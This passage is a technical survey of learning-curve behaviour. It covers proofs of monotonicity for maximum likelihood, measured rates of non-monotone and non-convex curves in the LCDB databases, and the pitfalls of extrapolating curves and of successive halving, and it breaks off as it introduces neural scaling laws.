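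Grünwald and van Ommen tried the same kind of tuning to choose η in their regression problem, and it failed badly. The difference may be that the noise in Sollich's problems has the same variance everywhere, so there is a correct noise level. In Grünwald and van Ommen's problem, no constant noise level is correct, and the evidence is itself a log-loss score that favours the misleading average. Evidence maximisation therefore seems to help when the tunable settings can correct the mismatch, but it does not always work.

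### Maximum likelihood with a correct model

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the training data are most probable, so it is empirical risk minimisation with the log loss. The negative result by Loog and colleagues for estimating a variance relies on data that are not normally distributed, whereas the COLT problem was whether the curve is monotone for normally distributed data.

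Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, proved that it is. Suppose the data are normal with known mean 0 and unknown variance v. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the average of the squared observations, u = (z₁² + … + zₙ²)/n. The excess log loss of the fitted model on new data is

½[ v/u − 1 + ln(u/v) ].

The ratio nu/v has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. The average of v/u is therefore n/(n − 2) for n above 2 and infinite otherwise, and the average of ln(u/v) is ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Together these give

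C(n) = ½[ ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2) + 2/(n − 2) ] for n ≥ 3.

This is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the fitted distribution is from the true one, averaged over training sets. It uses new data from the true distribution, so it equals the learning curve for the log loss minus the loss that no model can avoid. The reverse KL divergence instead uses data drawn from the fitted model, and its average over training sets is ½[ln(n/2) − ψ(n/2)].

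| n | Forward KL (excess log loss) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.635 |
| 2 | infinite | 0.289 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.227 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 |

Models fitted to small samples do much worse on the forward measure because the estimated variance is sometimes far too small, and the fitted model then assigns almost no probability to ordinary new observations.

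The forward curve is completely monotone, meaning that if n is treated as a continuous variable, the curve's derivatives alternate in sign, starting with a negative first derivative. Sellke and Yin show this by writing the curve as a mixture of decaying exponentials exp(−nt) with positive weights. Each exponential has derivatives with these alternating signs, so the mixture does too. The negative first derivative makes the curve monotone and the positive second derivative makes it convex, so it is well-behaved wherever it is finite.

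They prove the same for three broader cases:

- normal data in d dimensions with a known mean and an unknown covariance matrix, where the expected loss is finite for n > d + 1;
- the same data with an unknown mean as well, where it is finite for n > d + 2;
- Gamma distributions, which describe positive quantities such as waiting times, with known shape α and unknown scale, where it is finite for n > 1/α.

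The second case includes estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution together, which Loog and colleagues had been unable to analyse. Sellke and Yin also apply their result to linear regression with normal inputs and noise. This is consistent with the least-squares peak near n = d, because the theorem applies only past the peak, where n is large enough for the expected loss to be finite.

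Reverse KL is easier to handle and gives a more general result. When maximum likelihood is used to fit a regular exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal, Gamma, Poisson and binomial distributions, the expected reverse KL cannot rise from n to n + 1 samples, provided that the estimate exists at both sample sizes. This is because the reverse KL of the fit is a convex function of an average over the training data. An average of n + 1 values is also the mean of the n + 1 averages obtained by leaving out one value at a time. By convexity, the reverse KL of the fit to all n + 1 samples is therefore at most the mean reverse KL of the n + 1 fits that each leave one out, and taking expectations gives the result.

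But this implies little about performance on new data. For the Poisson and binomial distributions, the expected forward KL is infinite at every n. For example, a Poisson sample can be all zeros, and the fitted model then assigns zero probability to every positive count.

Variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced all the proofs. Sellke and Yin gave an unreleased version the one-dimensional problem, and it returned a proof for any number of dimensions. The public version later proved the same theorem on its first attempt, without access to the earlier proof. Sellke and Yin asked short follow-up questions, such as whether anything similar held for other distributions, then checked and edited the results. The only mathematical mistake they report was a reversed inequality in one bound, which did not affect the rest. According to OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025), outside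 specialists also reviewed the proof.

The theorems do not settle whether maximum likelihood is monotone in the log loss for other correctly specified families, such as a Gamma distribution with unknown shape or a mixture of several normal distributions. Loog and Viering also ask whether any consistent learner for regression is monotone on every problem. Such learners exist for classification, where the zero-one loss cannot exceed 1. They may not exist for regression with an unbounded loss such as the squared error, because a very rare example can raise the expected loss without limit.

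## How often measured learning curves misbehave

Most of the ill-behaved curves described so far come from problems that researchers designed to produce them, or from a few selected experiments, so they don't show how often curves misbehave. Two databases of measured curves give an estimate for ordinary classifiers on tabular data, where each row is an example and each column a feature.

Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023), in *LCDB 1.0*, trained 20 scikit-learn classifiers with default settings on 246 datasets. They used training sets of 16, 23, 32 and so on examples, each about 41% larger than the last, and averaged the error over 25 random splits of the data. For each curve they recorded the largest rise in error from one size to the next, and the largest amount by which the error at one size exceeded the average of the errors at the two neighbouring sizes. Large values of either measure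 were uncommon, especially when they ignored training sets smaller than 64 or 256. They concluded that the large majority of learning curves are "largely, well-behaved".

Yan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the first database, call this conclusion premature. The earlier analysis shows that large violations are uncommon but does not test whether the smaller ones are real. It also compares only neighbouring points on the curve, so it misses slow rises. If the error climbs by 0.005 at each of eight steps, this measure gives 0.005, although the total rise is 0.04.

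### A denser database

LCDB 1.1 covers 32 learners and 265 datasets. These include the 72 datasets of OpenML-CC18, a curated benchmark that leaves out overly easy problems, where a curve may already be flat at the first anchor. The anchors are 16, 18, 20, 21, 23 and so on, each about 9% larger than the last, so there are four times as many as in the earlier version.

For every learner and dataset, Yan and colleagues made five outer splits, each with 10% of the data held out for testing. Within each outer split they made five inner splits, each with 10% of the remaining data held out for validation. The learning curve is the validation error averaged over these 25 repeats. They trained most learners on the original features and on two rescaled versions. The project took about 800,000 CPU-hours.

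### Testing for a rise or a bump

Any measured curve wobbles, so the method has to separate real violations from noise. Suppose a curve has five anchors with these average errors:

| n | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The largest rise between any two anchors is 0.03, from n = 32 to n = 64. Each repeat uses the same split at both anchors, so a paired t-test can use the 25 differences. If these have a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard error of their mean is 0.04/√25 = 0.008, and t = 0.03/0.008 = 3.75. If the true curve were level between these anchors, a t this large would occur about once in 2,000 tries (p = 0.0005).

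But the method picked this pair because it had the largest rise, and five anchors form ten pairs, any of which could have shown a large rise by chance. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten, giving 0.005. The p-value is below this, so the curve counts as non-monotone.

The convexity test uses the anchor that lies furthest above a straight line between an earlier and a later anchor. Here that anchor is n = 64, which lies 0.037 above the line from n = 32 to n = 128 (the line's value there is 0.233). Five anchors also form ten triples, so the threshold is again 0.005, and with the same scatter this excess is significant too.

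A curve counts as peaking if it has a significant bump of this kind, a significant rise in error before it and a significant fall after it. It counts as dipping if the error at the last anchor is significantly higher than at some earlier one. The example may have a peak, depending on whether the fall from 0.27 to 0.22 is significant given its scatter, but it has no dip because the last error is the lowest.

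The correction is much stricter on real curves. A dataset with 5,000 examples leaves 4,050 for training, which allows 64 anchors. These form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so a rise counts only if its p-value is below 0.000025, and a bump only if its p-value is below 0.0000012. With the same scatter as before, a bump would have to be about 0.049 and a rise about 0.039, so the rise of 0.03 in the example would no longer count.

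### The overall rates

Without feature scaling, Yan and colleagues found the following shares of ill-behaved curves. They applied the same tests to the older database for comparison.

| Shape | LCDB 1.1, CC-18 (72 datasets) | LCDB 1.1, all 265 datasets | LCDB 1.0 (196 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-monotone | 9.9% | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| Non-convex | 11.5% | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| Either (ill-behaved) | 14.9% | 15.4% | 8.1% |
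| Peaking | 5.0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Dipping | 6.1% | 6.9% | 4.6% |

On the CC-18 datasets, 6.5% of curves violate both conditions, 3.4% only monotonicity and 5.0% only convexity.

Yan and colleagues describe their rate as almost twice the previous estimate, but the comparison is biased toward a higher rate in the new database. To make the correction equally strict for both databases, they interpolated the older curves until they had as many anchors as the new ones. Interpolated points add comparisons without adding any new rises, so the threshold for the older curves was stricter than their original anchors required. The two databases also contain different learners. Only the new one includes TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that misbehaves often, and without it the CC-18 rate would fall to 12.7%.

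The two conclusions are closer than they sound, because if 15% of curves have a significant violation, a large majority (85%) still do not.

### A few learners cause most of the trouble

The average hides large differences between learners. This table shows a selection, again without feature scaling:

| Learner | Ill-behaved, all datasets | Ill-behaved, CC-18 | Peaking, CC-18 | Dipping, CC-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
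| CatBoost | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TabPFN v2 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.8% | 5.6% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest centroid | 7.9% | 5.6% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% | 20.8% | 13.9% | 4.2% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 24.9% | 20.8% | 2.8% | 19.4% |
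| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 37.7% | 48.6% | 37.5% | 1.4% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) | 45.7% | 52.8% | 12.5% | 30.6% |
| Sigmoid SVM | 58.1% | 65.3% | 2.8% | 56.9% |
| TabNet | 74.3% | 72.2% | 33.3% | 1.4% |

The learners whose curves misbehave least are mostly decision trees and methods that combine many of them, such as CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting. TabPFN v2 is a neural network pretrained to handle new tables. It accepts only small datasets, so its rate is based on 210 of the 265 datasets, some of which its developers used when they designed it.

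Across 27 learners on CC-18, an average of 14.9% of learning curves are ill-behaved. Five learners (TabNet, the sigmoid SVM, QDA, LDA and the multilayer perceptron) account for two thirds of the ill-behaved curves, and the other 22 average about 6%. The 14.9% apparently includes QDA, although Yan and colleagues say they excluded it because some of its curves were not reproducible. Without QDA, the average would be 13.5%.

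The least-squares theory can explain some of these rates. LDA, which extends Fisher's discriminant to any number of classes, has an error peak where the number of examples is close to the number of features, as the theory predicts. LDA's true rate is probably higher than 37.5%, because about 15% of the CC-18 datasets have fewer than 16 features, so their peaks fall before the first anchor. The ridge classifier is closely related to LDA and also peaks.

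The learning curves of the multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network, peaked at the same few training set sizes on many datasets. Yan and colleagues traced this to how scikit-learn divides the training set into mini-batches, small groups of examples that the network processes one group at a time. With a batch size of 200, a training set of 401 leaves a single example in the final batch, and such tiny batches disrupt training. These peaks are an artefact of the software and are unrelated to the interpolation threshold. The network's curves also had some phase transitions.

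Most of TabNet's violations are of convexity. Its error often drops suddenly at small training set sizes, sometimes more than once in the same curve. Yan and colleagues suspect that its default settings suit only large datasets, and it was competitive only on those with more than 10,000 training examples. They also ran it without early stopping, which its developers used, so the 74% applies to one configuration of TabNet.

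More than half of the curves for the sigmoid SVM, which compares inputs through an S-shaped function, end above an earlier low, and LCDB 1.1 offers no explanation for this. Nearest centroid was already known to dip in constructed problems like the one described earlier, and LCDB 1.1 shows that it also dips on real data. Even tree ensembles dip severely on a dataset of endgame positions from the board game dou shou qi.

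How often someone encounters an ill-behaved curve depends on which learners they use. Someone who always uses gradient boosting can expect one on about one dataset in fifty, while someone who compares all 27 learners on a new dataset can expect about four. Avoiding a few odd datasets would not prevent this, because ill-behaved curves occurred on almost all of the datasets.

### Feature scaling helps some learners and harms others

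Many learners are sensitive to the units of the features, so careless data preparation might explain the violations. Yan and colleagues tried two standard remedies: min-max scaling, which maps each feature to the range from 0 to 1, and standardisation, which gives each feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The share of ill-behaved curves on CC-18 fell from 14.9% to 13.5% with min-max scaling and 11.2% with standardisation. These averages cover different sets of learners, because only the unscaled one includes TabNet and three other recent learners, and two naive Bayes learners failed on standardised data, which contain negative numbers. For the 21 learners with results in all three versions, the share fell from 15.1% to 13.4% with min-max scaling and 12.2% with standardisation, so the first set of figures exaggerates the benefit of standardisation.

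| Learner (ill-behaved, CC-18) | No scaling | Min-max | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid SVM | 65.3% | 62.5% | 47.2% |
| LDA | 48.6% | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 29.2% | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| Bernoulli naive Bayes | 26.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Ridge classifier | 20.8% | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 20.8% | 25.0% | 29.2% |
| Nearest centroid | 5.6% | 18.1% | 6.9% |

Standardisation largely fixes the multilayer perceptron's misbehaving curves, because it makes training converge even with awkward batches. The ridge classifier's curves improve only with min-max scaling, plausibly because squeezing the features into a narrow range shrinks their variance, so a ridge penalty of fixed strength has more effect.

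Scaling features cannot help LDA, because if a feature is multiplied by some number, LDA divides that feature's weight by the same number and makes the same predictions. Yan and colleagues attribute the small remaining differences to numerical error.

One version of the database calculates the scaling from the training set alone, and a second uses the whole dataset, including the held-out part. Using the whole dataset changed at least one anchor significantly in 12.3% of the min-max curves and 8.3% of the standardised ones. This is harmless for someone who has all the data and only wants to choose a model quickly, but not for someone estimating how much more data to collect.

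### How much the rate depends on the test

Each test could wrongly flag up to 5% of well-behaved curves, so Yan and colleagues treat only rates above 5% as meaningful. But a curve counts as ill-behaved if it fails either of two tests, so the threshold for that category should be closer to 10%. The rate in the new database (14.9%) exceeds that threshold, but the rate in the old one (8.1%) does not.

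The actual false-alarm rate is probably much lower than 5% per test, at least for curves that clearly fall. At 5%, gradient boosting and CatBoost should each have had three or four false alarms on the 72 CC-18 datasets, and neither had any. However, a t-test assumes independent measurements, and the 25 repeats are overlapping splits of a single dataset, so the p-values are somewhat too small, which makes false alarms more likely.

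Holm's method, a less conservative correction, raises the share of ill-behaved curves to 19%. It compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold as Bonferroni and relaxes the threshold only for the others, so it could not flag more curves if it tested only the same pair of anchors. The increase probably comes from testing every pair, since the largest rise is not always the most certain one.

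The tests for peaking and dipping also differ in strictness. Every peak contains a rise, so every peaking curve should count as non-monotone, yet 33.3% of TabNet's CC-18 curves count as peaking and only 11.1% as non-monotone. The separate rates for peaks and dips are therefore less reliable than the overall rate.

A much looser test gives a much higher figure. In *Non-Monotonicity in Empirical Learning Curves*, Socol (2023) retrained 11 of the LCDB 1.0 learners at closely spaced sizes around each anchor and fitted a straight line to each anchor's errors. A curve counted as non-monotone if the line sloped upwards at two anchors in a row. Even when the analysis started at 256 training examples, 62% of curves (256 of 413) were non-monotone, and the rate rose to 87% when it started at 16.

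The rule ignores how steep or how certain the slopes are. Once a curve has flattened out, each slope is about as likely to point up as down, and over eight such anchors the chance of two upward slopes in a row is 79%. Socol also used only the datasets on which training was fastest, many of them small, and calls the result inconclusive. The ranking of learners only partly agrees with LCDB 1.1. LDA has one of the highest rates of misbehaviour, at 84 of 105 curves, and extremely randomised trees, a relative of the random forest, have the lowest, at 4 of 38. But logistic regression (30 of 37) and gradient boosting (11 of 14), which behave well in LCDB 1.1, misbehave about as often as LDA here and more often than the sigmoid SVM (16 of 29).

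None of these rates measures how harmful a violation is. The dummy classifier, which always predicts the most common class in its training set, shows this most clearly. Yan and colleagues left it out of their averages. On CC-18, 69.4% of its curves are significantly ill-behaved, but 73.6% are flat, meaning that the error varies by less than 5% of the range they used for scaling. At least 43% are therefore both, so a rise can be consistent across repeats and still be too small to matter. Across the other learners, however, larger violations were associated with worse fits of the usual learning-curve formulas.

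### Dips that may not be permanent

In these tables, "dipping" means only that a curve ends above an earlier low. We can't tell from a finite curve whether the error would stay above that low with unlimited data. In the least-squares example with 100 features, a curve that stopped at n = 90 would count as dipping, although the error comes back down after n = 100. LDA dips on 7.2% of all 265 datasets but only 1.4% of the CC-18 ones, perhaps because a larger share of the full collection has curves that end close to LDA's peak.

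The count can also miss permanent dipping, because a curve that is still falling at its last anchor may start to rise later. The 6.1% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on permanent dipping. The sigmoid SVM is the strongest candidate for permanent dipping, since it dips on more than half of the datasets and scaling barely changes this.

### Tuned learners and other kinds of problem

The largest gap in this evidence is that every learner ran with default settings, which people usually tune in practice. Yan and colleagues argue that the community chose reasonable defaults, and they leave tuning to later work because it requires a lot of computation.

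One small experiment suggests that tuning can make learning curves better behaved. *To Tune or not to Tune* (Bhaskaran, 2022) compared default and tuned versions of nearest neighbours and decision trees on 20 datasets, repeating the tuning at every anchor. On four datasets, tuning smoothed out rises in error that the default learner had shown. On one of these, the default nearest-neighbour classifier got worse beyond about 250 examples, while the tuned one kept improving. Tuning brought no clear benefit at the smallest anchors, where there were too few examples to choose good settings. Bhaskaran judged the shapes of the curves by eye. Both learners are also among the better-behaved ones in LCDB 1.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning would fix the curves of LDA or the sigmoid SVM.

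das Neves Brito (2025), in *Building an experimental learning curve database*, varied the settings of a single learner instead. The database contains curves for 1,000 random configurations of gradient boosting on each of ten datasets, again with 25 repeats. It could show whether a learner that behaves well by default also does so with unusual settings, but das Neves Brito inspected the shapes only briefly and did not test them. The average curve for one dataset, of EEG recordings, is S-shaped. This alone does not make it non-convex, since the anchors are logarithmically spaced.

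The rates also apply only to the error rate of classifiers on tabular data. LCDB 1.1 also stores the log loss, the AUC and the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms), but Yan and colleagues analysed none of them. The log loss could behave quite differently, because a single confident mistake can dominate it while hardly affecting the error rate. The least-squares results give good reason to expect peaks in regression, but these databases don't show how common they are.

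## Extrapolating a learning curve from small training sets

Someone who has 200 labelled examples and is deciding whether to pay for 2,000 can measure only the beginning of the learning curve. The usual approach is to fit a formula to that part and use it to predict performance at 2,000 examples. This works only if the rest of the curve continues the same shape, which is often not the case for ill-behaved curves.

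### The procedure and its formulas

The engineer measures the learner's average error at a few training set sizes, then fits the formula by minimising its squared distance to these averages. Viering and Loog point out that a common shortcut, fitting a straight line to the logarithms, does not minimise the squared error in the original units. That requires a nonlinear method such as Levenberg–Marquardt. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, also gave less weight to sizes where the error varied more between training sets. For 16 image classifiers, this predicted the error at sizes left out of the fit better than equal weights did.

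These formulas are common choices for an error curve, with a, b and k positive unless noted:

| Name | Formula | Possible shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | a·n⁻ᵇ | convex, falls to zero |
| Power law with offset | a·n⁻ᵇ + c | convex, falls to c |
| Shifted power law (POW4) | a·(n + k)⁻ᵇ + c, where k can be negative | convex, falls to c |
| Morgan–Mercer–Flodin (MMF4) | (ab + c·nᵏ) / (b + nᵏ), with a above c | falls from a to c; S-shaped if k is above 1 |
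| Weibull (WBL4) | c + b·exp(−a·nᵏ) | falls from b + c to c; S-shaped if k is above 1 |

The offset c represents the error that remains with unlimited data, which is rarely zero in practice. Viering and Loog report that the power law with offset did best overall at extrapolation in a comparison by Gu and co-authors. They also describe a study of the decision-tree program C4.5 on 121 datasets. At least one formula fitted well on 86 of these, and among those 86 an exponential with offset had the lowest error on 64 and the power law with offset on only 13. But that study measured error on the same points used to fit the formulas, and Mohr and van Rijn stress that the formula that best fits the measured anchors is not always the one that best predicts larger ones.

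Each formula in the table either falls throughout or rises throughout, depending on the signs of its parameters, so none can represent a peak or a dip that follows an initial fall. Some can represent phase transitions, because an S-shaped curve can stay nearly level and then drop. Yan and colleagues found that MMF4 fits such curves well. This helps extrapolation only if some of the anchors lie beyond the drop, because a level stretch alone does not determine where the drop will occur.

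### Forecasts from either side of a peak

In the least-squares example with 100 features, the excess risk past the peak is 25/(n − 101). It is 0.510 at n = 150 and 0.253 at n = 200. A power law through these two points has the exponent

b = ln(0.510/0.253) / ln(200/150) ≈ 2.44

and predicts 0.0009 at n = 2,000. The true value is 0.013, about 15 times as high. The forecast is too optimistic because the error falls unusually fast just after a peak. The true curve's local exponent is n/(n − 101), which is 3.1 at n = 150 and 2.0 at n = 200 but only 1.05 at n = 2,000.

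Adding an offset to the power law produces the opposite error. If the engineer also measures 0.168 at n = 250 and fits the power law with offset through all three points, the exponent becomes 3.3 and the curve levels off at 0.090. The forecast for n = 2,000 is about seven times too high. Real forecasts usually need the offset, though, because the measured loss includes an unknown amount of noise variance.

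The shifted power law can match the true curve exactly, with k = −101 and b = 1, so it could forecast correctly from error-free anchors past the peak. But with only four noisy anchors, its four parameters can also fit the noise.

Before the peak, the same method misses the rise entirely. The excess risk is 0.863 at n = 20 and 0.769 at n = 40, and a power law through these points just keeps falling slowly:

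| Anchors used | Formula | Forecast at n = 98 | Forecast at n = 200 | Forecast at n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40 | power law | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 150, 200 | power law | – | (fitted) | 0.0009 |
| 150, 200, 250 | power law with offset | – | (fitted) | 0.090 |
| True excess risk | – | 24.5 | 0.25 | 0.013 |

At n = 98, the true value is 37 times the forecast. But beyond about n = 141 the forecast is too pessimistic, and at n = 2,000 it is 30 times the true value. An engineer who trusted the forecast might give up on a learner that needs only a few hundred more examples.

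A formula flexible enough to turn upwards would not solve this, because the early anchors do not show where the turn should be, just as they could not be used to distinguish the two nearest-centroid problems with opposite outcomes. Knowing how the learner works does help. For isotropic normal features and a known d, the exact least-squares formula has only two unknowns, the signal strength and the noise variance, and two exact anchors before the peak would determine both.

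Error bars around a forecast do not cover this kind of mistake. Mohr and van Rijn distinguish uncertainty about the curve's value and the formula's parameters from uncertainty about whether the formula is suitable. They know of no method that explicitly addresses the latter. The anchors in the example contain no measurement noise, so an interval based on noise would have zero width even though the forecast is wrong by a factor of 15. A good fit is also weak evidence about what causes a curve's shape. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that three mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

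A peak also undermines the usual way of planning how much data to collect. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as finding the smallest n at which expected performance exceeds a target. A stricter version requires a high proportion of training sets, such as 80%, to reach the target. The paper calls improvement with sample size a central assumption and notes that extrapolation from pilot data has had variable accuracy. If the target in the least-squares example is an excess risk of at most 0.80, the learner first meets it with 32 examples, stops meeting it after 62, and meets it again from 133. A planner who correctly calculates that 32 examples are enough, but collects 90 for safety, gets an excess risk of 2.60.

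The pmsims software simulates datasets and trains models on them instead of only extrapolating from a pilot study. These simulations could reveal a peak in the learning curve before anyone collects the data, if they include training set sizes near the peak and resemble the real problem.

### How well the formulas fit measured curves

Yan and colleagues tested POW4, MMF4 and WBL4 on the measured curves in LCDB 1.1, leaving out flat curves, which any formula fits easily. For POW4, the mean squared error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was over ten times larger on non-monotone curves than on monotone ones. It was also over ten times larger on non-convex curves than on convex ones. Larger violations of monotonicity or convexity were associated with worse fits. The other two formulas gave similar results.

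Each formula was scored on the same points used to fit it, so this experiment measured interpolation. It shows that the formulas describe ill-behaved curves badly, but not how much worse their forecasts are. Also, a tenfold difference in squared error corresponds to only about a threefold difference in the typical size of the error.

Part of the result follows from the formulas themselves. If a measured curve rises by δ between two anchors, a formula that never rises must miss at least one of them by δ/2 or more, whatever its parameters, and its squared errors at the two anchors must add up to at least δ²/2. The measurements show that the resulting misfit is large compared with the usual misfit on a well-behaved curve.

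### Stopping when the curve looks flat

Progressive sampling avoids long-range forecasts, but it needs a test for whether the curve has levelled off. Provost, Jensen and Oates estimate the slope by training at several sizes close to each anchor, and stop when the slope is near zero. Mohr and van Rijn question whether this saves time. If training time is proportional to n, one run at an anchor of 40% of the data and two more near it alone take 120% as long as one run on the full dataset.

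A slope near zero can also mean that the curve has reached a local minimum. In the least-squares example, the excess risk is 0.7553 at n = 48, 0.7550 at n = 49 and 0.7551 at n = 50. The rule would stop there, although the excess risk would fall to 0.013 with 2,000 examples. A simpler rule, which stops as soon as the error gets worse, would fail at almost the same point. In preliminary tests for their work on dynamic sampling, John and Langley found that this simpler rule often stopped too early. Mohr and van Rijn attribute that to random variation between measurements rather than real rises in the error.

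If the learner dips, however, stopping at the minimum is right. The curve can look the same around the minimum in both cases, so the engineer cannot decide from the slope whether to stop or continue. The training error can also help. If it is still near zero when the test error starts to rise, a much larger sample is worth trying.

### Choosing between learners

Successive halving chooses a learner by training every candidate on a small sample, dropping the worst ones, giving the rest more data, and repeating until one is left. The textbook version drops half the candidates and doubles the sample in each round. The method saves a lot of computation, but it ranks learners only by their latest error and assumes that those doing badly now will still do badly with more data.

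Crossing curves break this assumption even if every curve is well-behaved. Suppose learner A has an error of 0.20 + 1/n and learner B has an error of 0.10 + 6/n. Both curves are monotone and convex, but they cross at n = 50.

| n | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.263 | 0.475 |
| 32 | 0.231 | 0.288 |
| 59 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 1,000 | 0.201 | 0.106 |

Successive halving drops B if it starts at n = 16 but keeps B if it starts at n = 59. B would have ended with about half the error of A.

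Yan and colleagues tested successive halving on the CC-18 datasets with two groups of five learners, one whose learning curves rarely cross and one whose curves often do. In the first group, it almost always chose the best or second-best learner. In the second, when it started with 16 examples, it missed both in about 80% of cases. Picking one of the five at random would miss both in 60% of cases, so the early ranking was worse than chance. Starting with 59 examples narrowed the gap between the groups.

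The experiment compared groups with few and many crossings, not well-behaved and ill-behaved curves, so it does not measure the harm from non-monotonicity. A curve with a peak may lie above all the others and never cross them, but a peak can also cause a temporary crossing. If a round of successive halving uses about as many examples as there are features, it may drop linear discriminant analysis at its worst point, although its performance would have recovered in the next round.

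*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LCDB curves. Dropping learners early seemed to work well on a dataset where good and bad learners separated early, and seemed riskier where many learners had similar errors at first. This interpretation is based on inspecting the average curves for three datasets.

If the curves were known to be convex, a more cautious rule would be possible. The straight line through the last two anchors of a convex curve is a lower limit on its error at every larger size, so the rule could safely drop a learner whose line stays above the error another learner has already reached. It would keep learner B at n = 32, because B's line falls below zero before n = 64. But it would drop a learner on the plateau before a phase transition, just before its error improved, because the learner's line is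 nearly level there.

### Extrapolators trained on other curves

Researchers can train an extrapolator on many complete curves instead of choosing a formula, then use it to complete a new curve. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a transformer called LC-PFN on up to 10 million artificial curves. Each was a weighted sum of three kinds of formula (a power law, a Weibull-like curve and a logarithmic one) plus noise. The network was given the beginning of each curve and learned to predict a probability distribution for its later values. It extrapolates a real curve in a single pass that takes less than 0.1 seconds, whereas the best version of the older method, which searches through thousands of candidate parameter settings, took over 100 seconds.

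On 20,000 real curves from neural networks trained on tables, images, text and protein sequences, LC-PFN predicted about as well as the older method or better. Using its predictions to abandon unpromising training runs made the search for good models two to six times faster on 45 of 53 tasks. This approach failed on the three tasks from one image benchmark, as did the other stopping rules the researchers tried. They think this is because those curves have an inflection point, which none of the artificial curves used to train LC-PFN had.

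All of these were training curves, not learning curves. LC-PFN would also have trouble with many ill-behaved learning curves, because its artificial curves always end better than they start, and Adriaensen and colleagues leave double descent to future work. Viering, Adriaensen and co-authors later adapted the method from epochs to sample size in *From Epoch to Sample Size* (2024), with new priors based on data. Turan, Tax and co-authors also learn the shapes of sample-size curves from data in *Learning Learning Curves* (2025). Yan and colleagues cite that paper for the point that most formulas are too rigid for non-monotone and non-convex curves.

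In *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026) use the average of past curves, and how strongly their values at different points vary together, to set up a Gaussian process that completes a new curve. They tested the method on neural networks trained for 50 epochs on 35 tabular datasets, so these too were training curves only. The method predicted later values better than power laws, LC-PFN and the last observed value, especially when little of the curve was available. But unlike LC-PFN, it had access to other curves from the same dataset, so the comparison with LC-PFN partly measures the value of that extra information.

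Someone deciding whether to collect more data rarely has learning curves that extend to larger samples from the same source, because nobody has yet trained on such samples. They would have to use curves from other datasets, where a least-squares learner peaks at a different training set size n because the number of features d differs. Averaging these curves would probably blur the peaks into a low bump. Plotting each curve against n/d before averaging should align the peaks, but only for learners whose peak depends on d.

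The last observed value is a useful baseline because using it requires no assumptions about the curve's shape. Yan and colleagues note that fitted formulas often do no better than choosing the learner with the lowest error so far. This applies to choosing between learners, where a badly fitted curve can change a ranking that was already correct. For predicting the error itself, a formula can do better than the last value even when it is badly wrong. In the least-squares example, the true error at n = 2,000 is 0.013, and the power law's prediction of 0.0009 is much closer to it than the last observed value, 0.253 at n = 200.

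### Checks on a forecast

The most useful precaution is to work out where the interpolation threshold should be and place anchors densely around it. For an unpenalised linear model, the threshold is near the number of non-negligible features. Anchors that double in size can miss a peak almost completely. With 100 features, an engineer who measured at 32, 64, 128 and 256 would see excess risks of 0.80, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.16, and might mistake the peak for noise. Anchors 9% apart, as in LCDB 1.1, would include 91, 99 and 108, where the excess risk is 2.9, infinite and 3.6.

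A useful check is also to fit the curve without the largest anchor and compare the prediction with the value measured there, as Hoiem and colleagues did. This catches some errors after a peak. In the least-squares example, a power law through n = 110 and n = 150 predicts 0.11 at n = 200, where the true value is 0.25. Before the peak, the check gives false reassurance, because a power law through n = 10 and n = 20 predicts the value at n = 40 to within 5%.

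Another warning sign is an exponent that changes from one pair of anchors to the next. A true power law would give the same exponent each time, but past the peak the exponent is 2.44 between n = 150 and 200, 1.59 between 200 and 400, and 1.23 between 400 and 800. Fitting more than one formula is another easy test. The predictions of the power laws with and without an offset differed by a factor of about 100 at n = 2,000, which should be reason enough not to rely on either.

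## Forecasts from neural scaling laws

So far the learner has mostly stayed the same while its training set grew. Developers of large language models usually change both. They train a series of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model. A neural scaling law is a formula of this kind. It relates a network's loss to its number of weights N, the number of training tokens D, or the compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The most widely used one comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and co-authors:

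L(N, D) = e + a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

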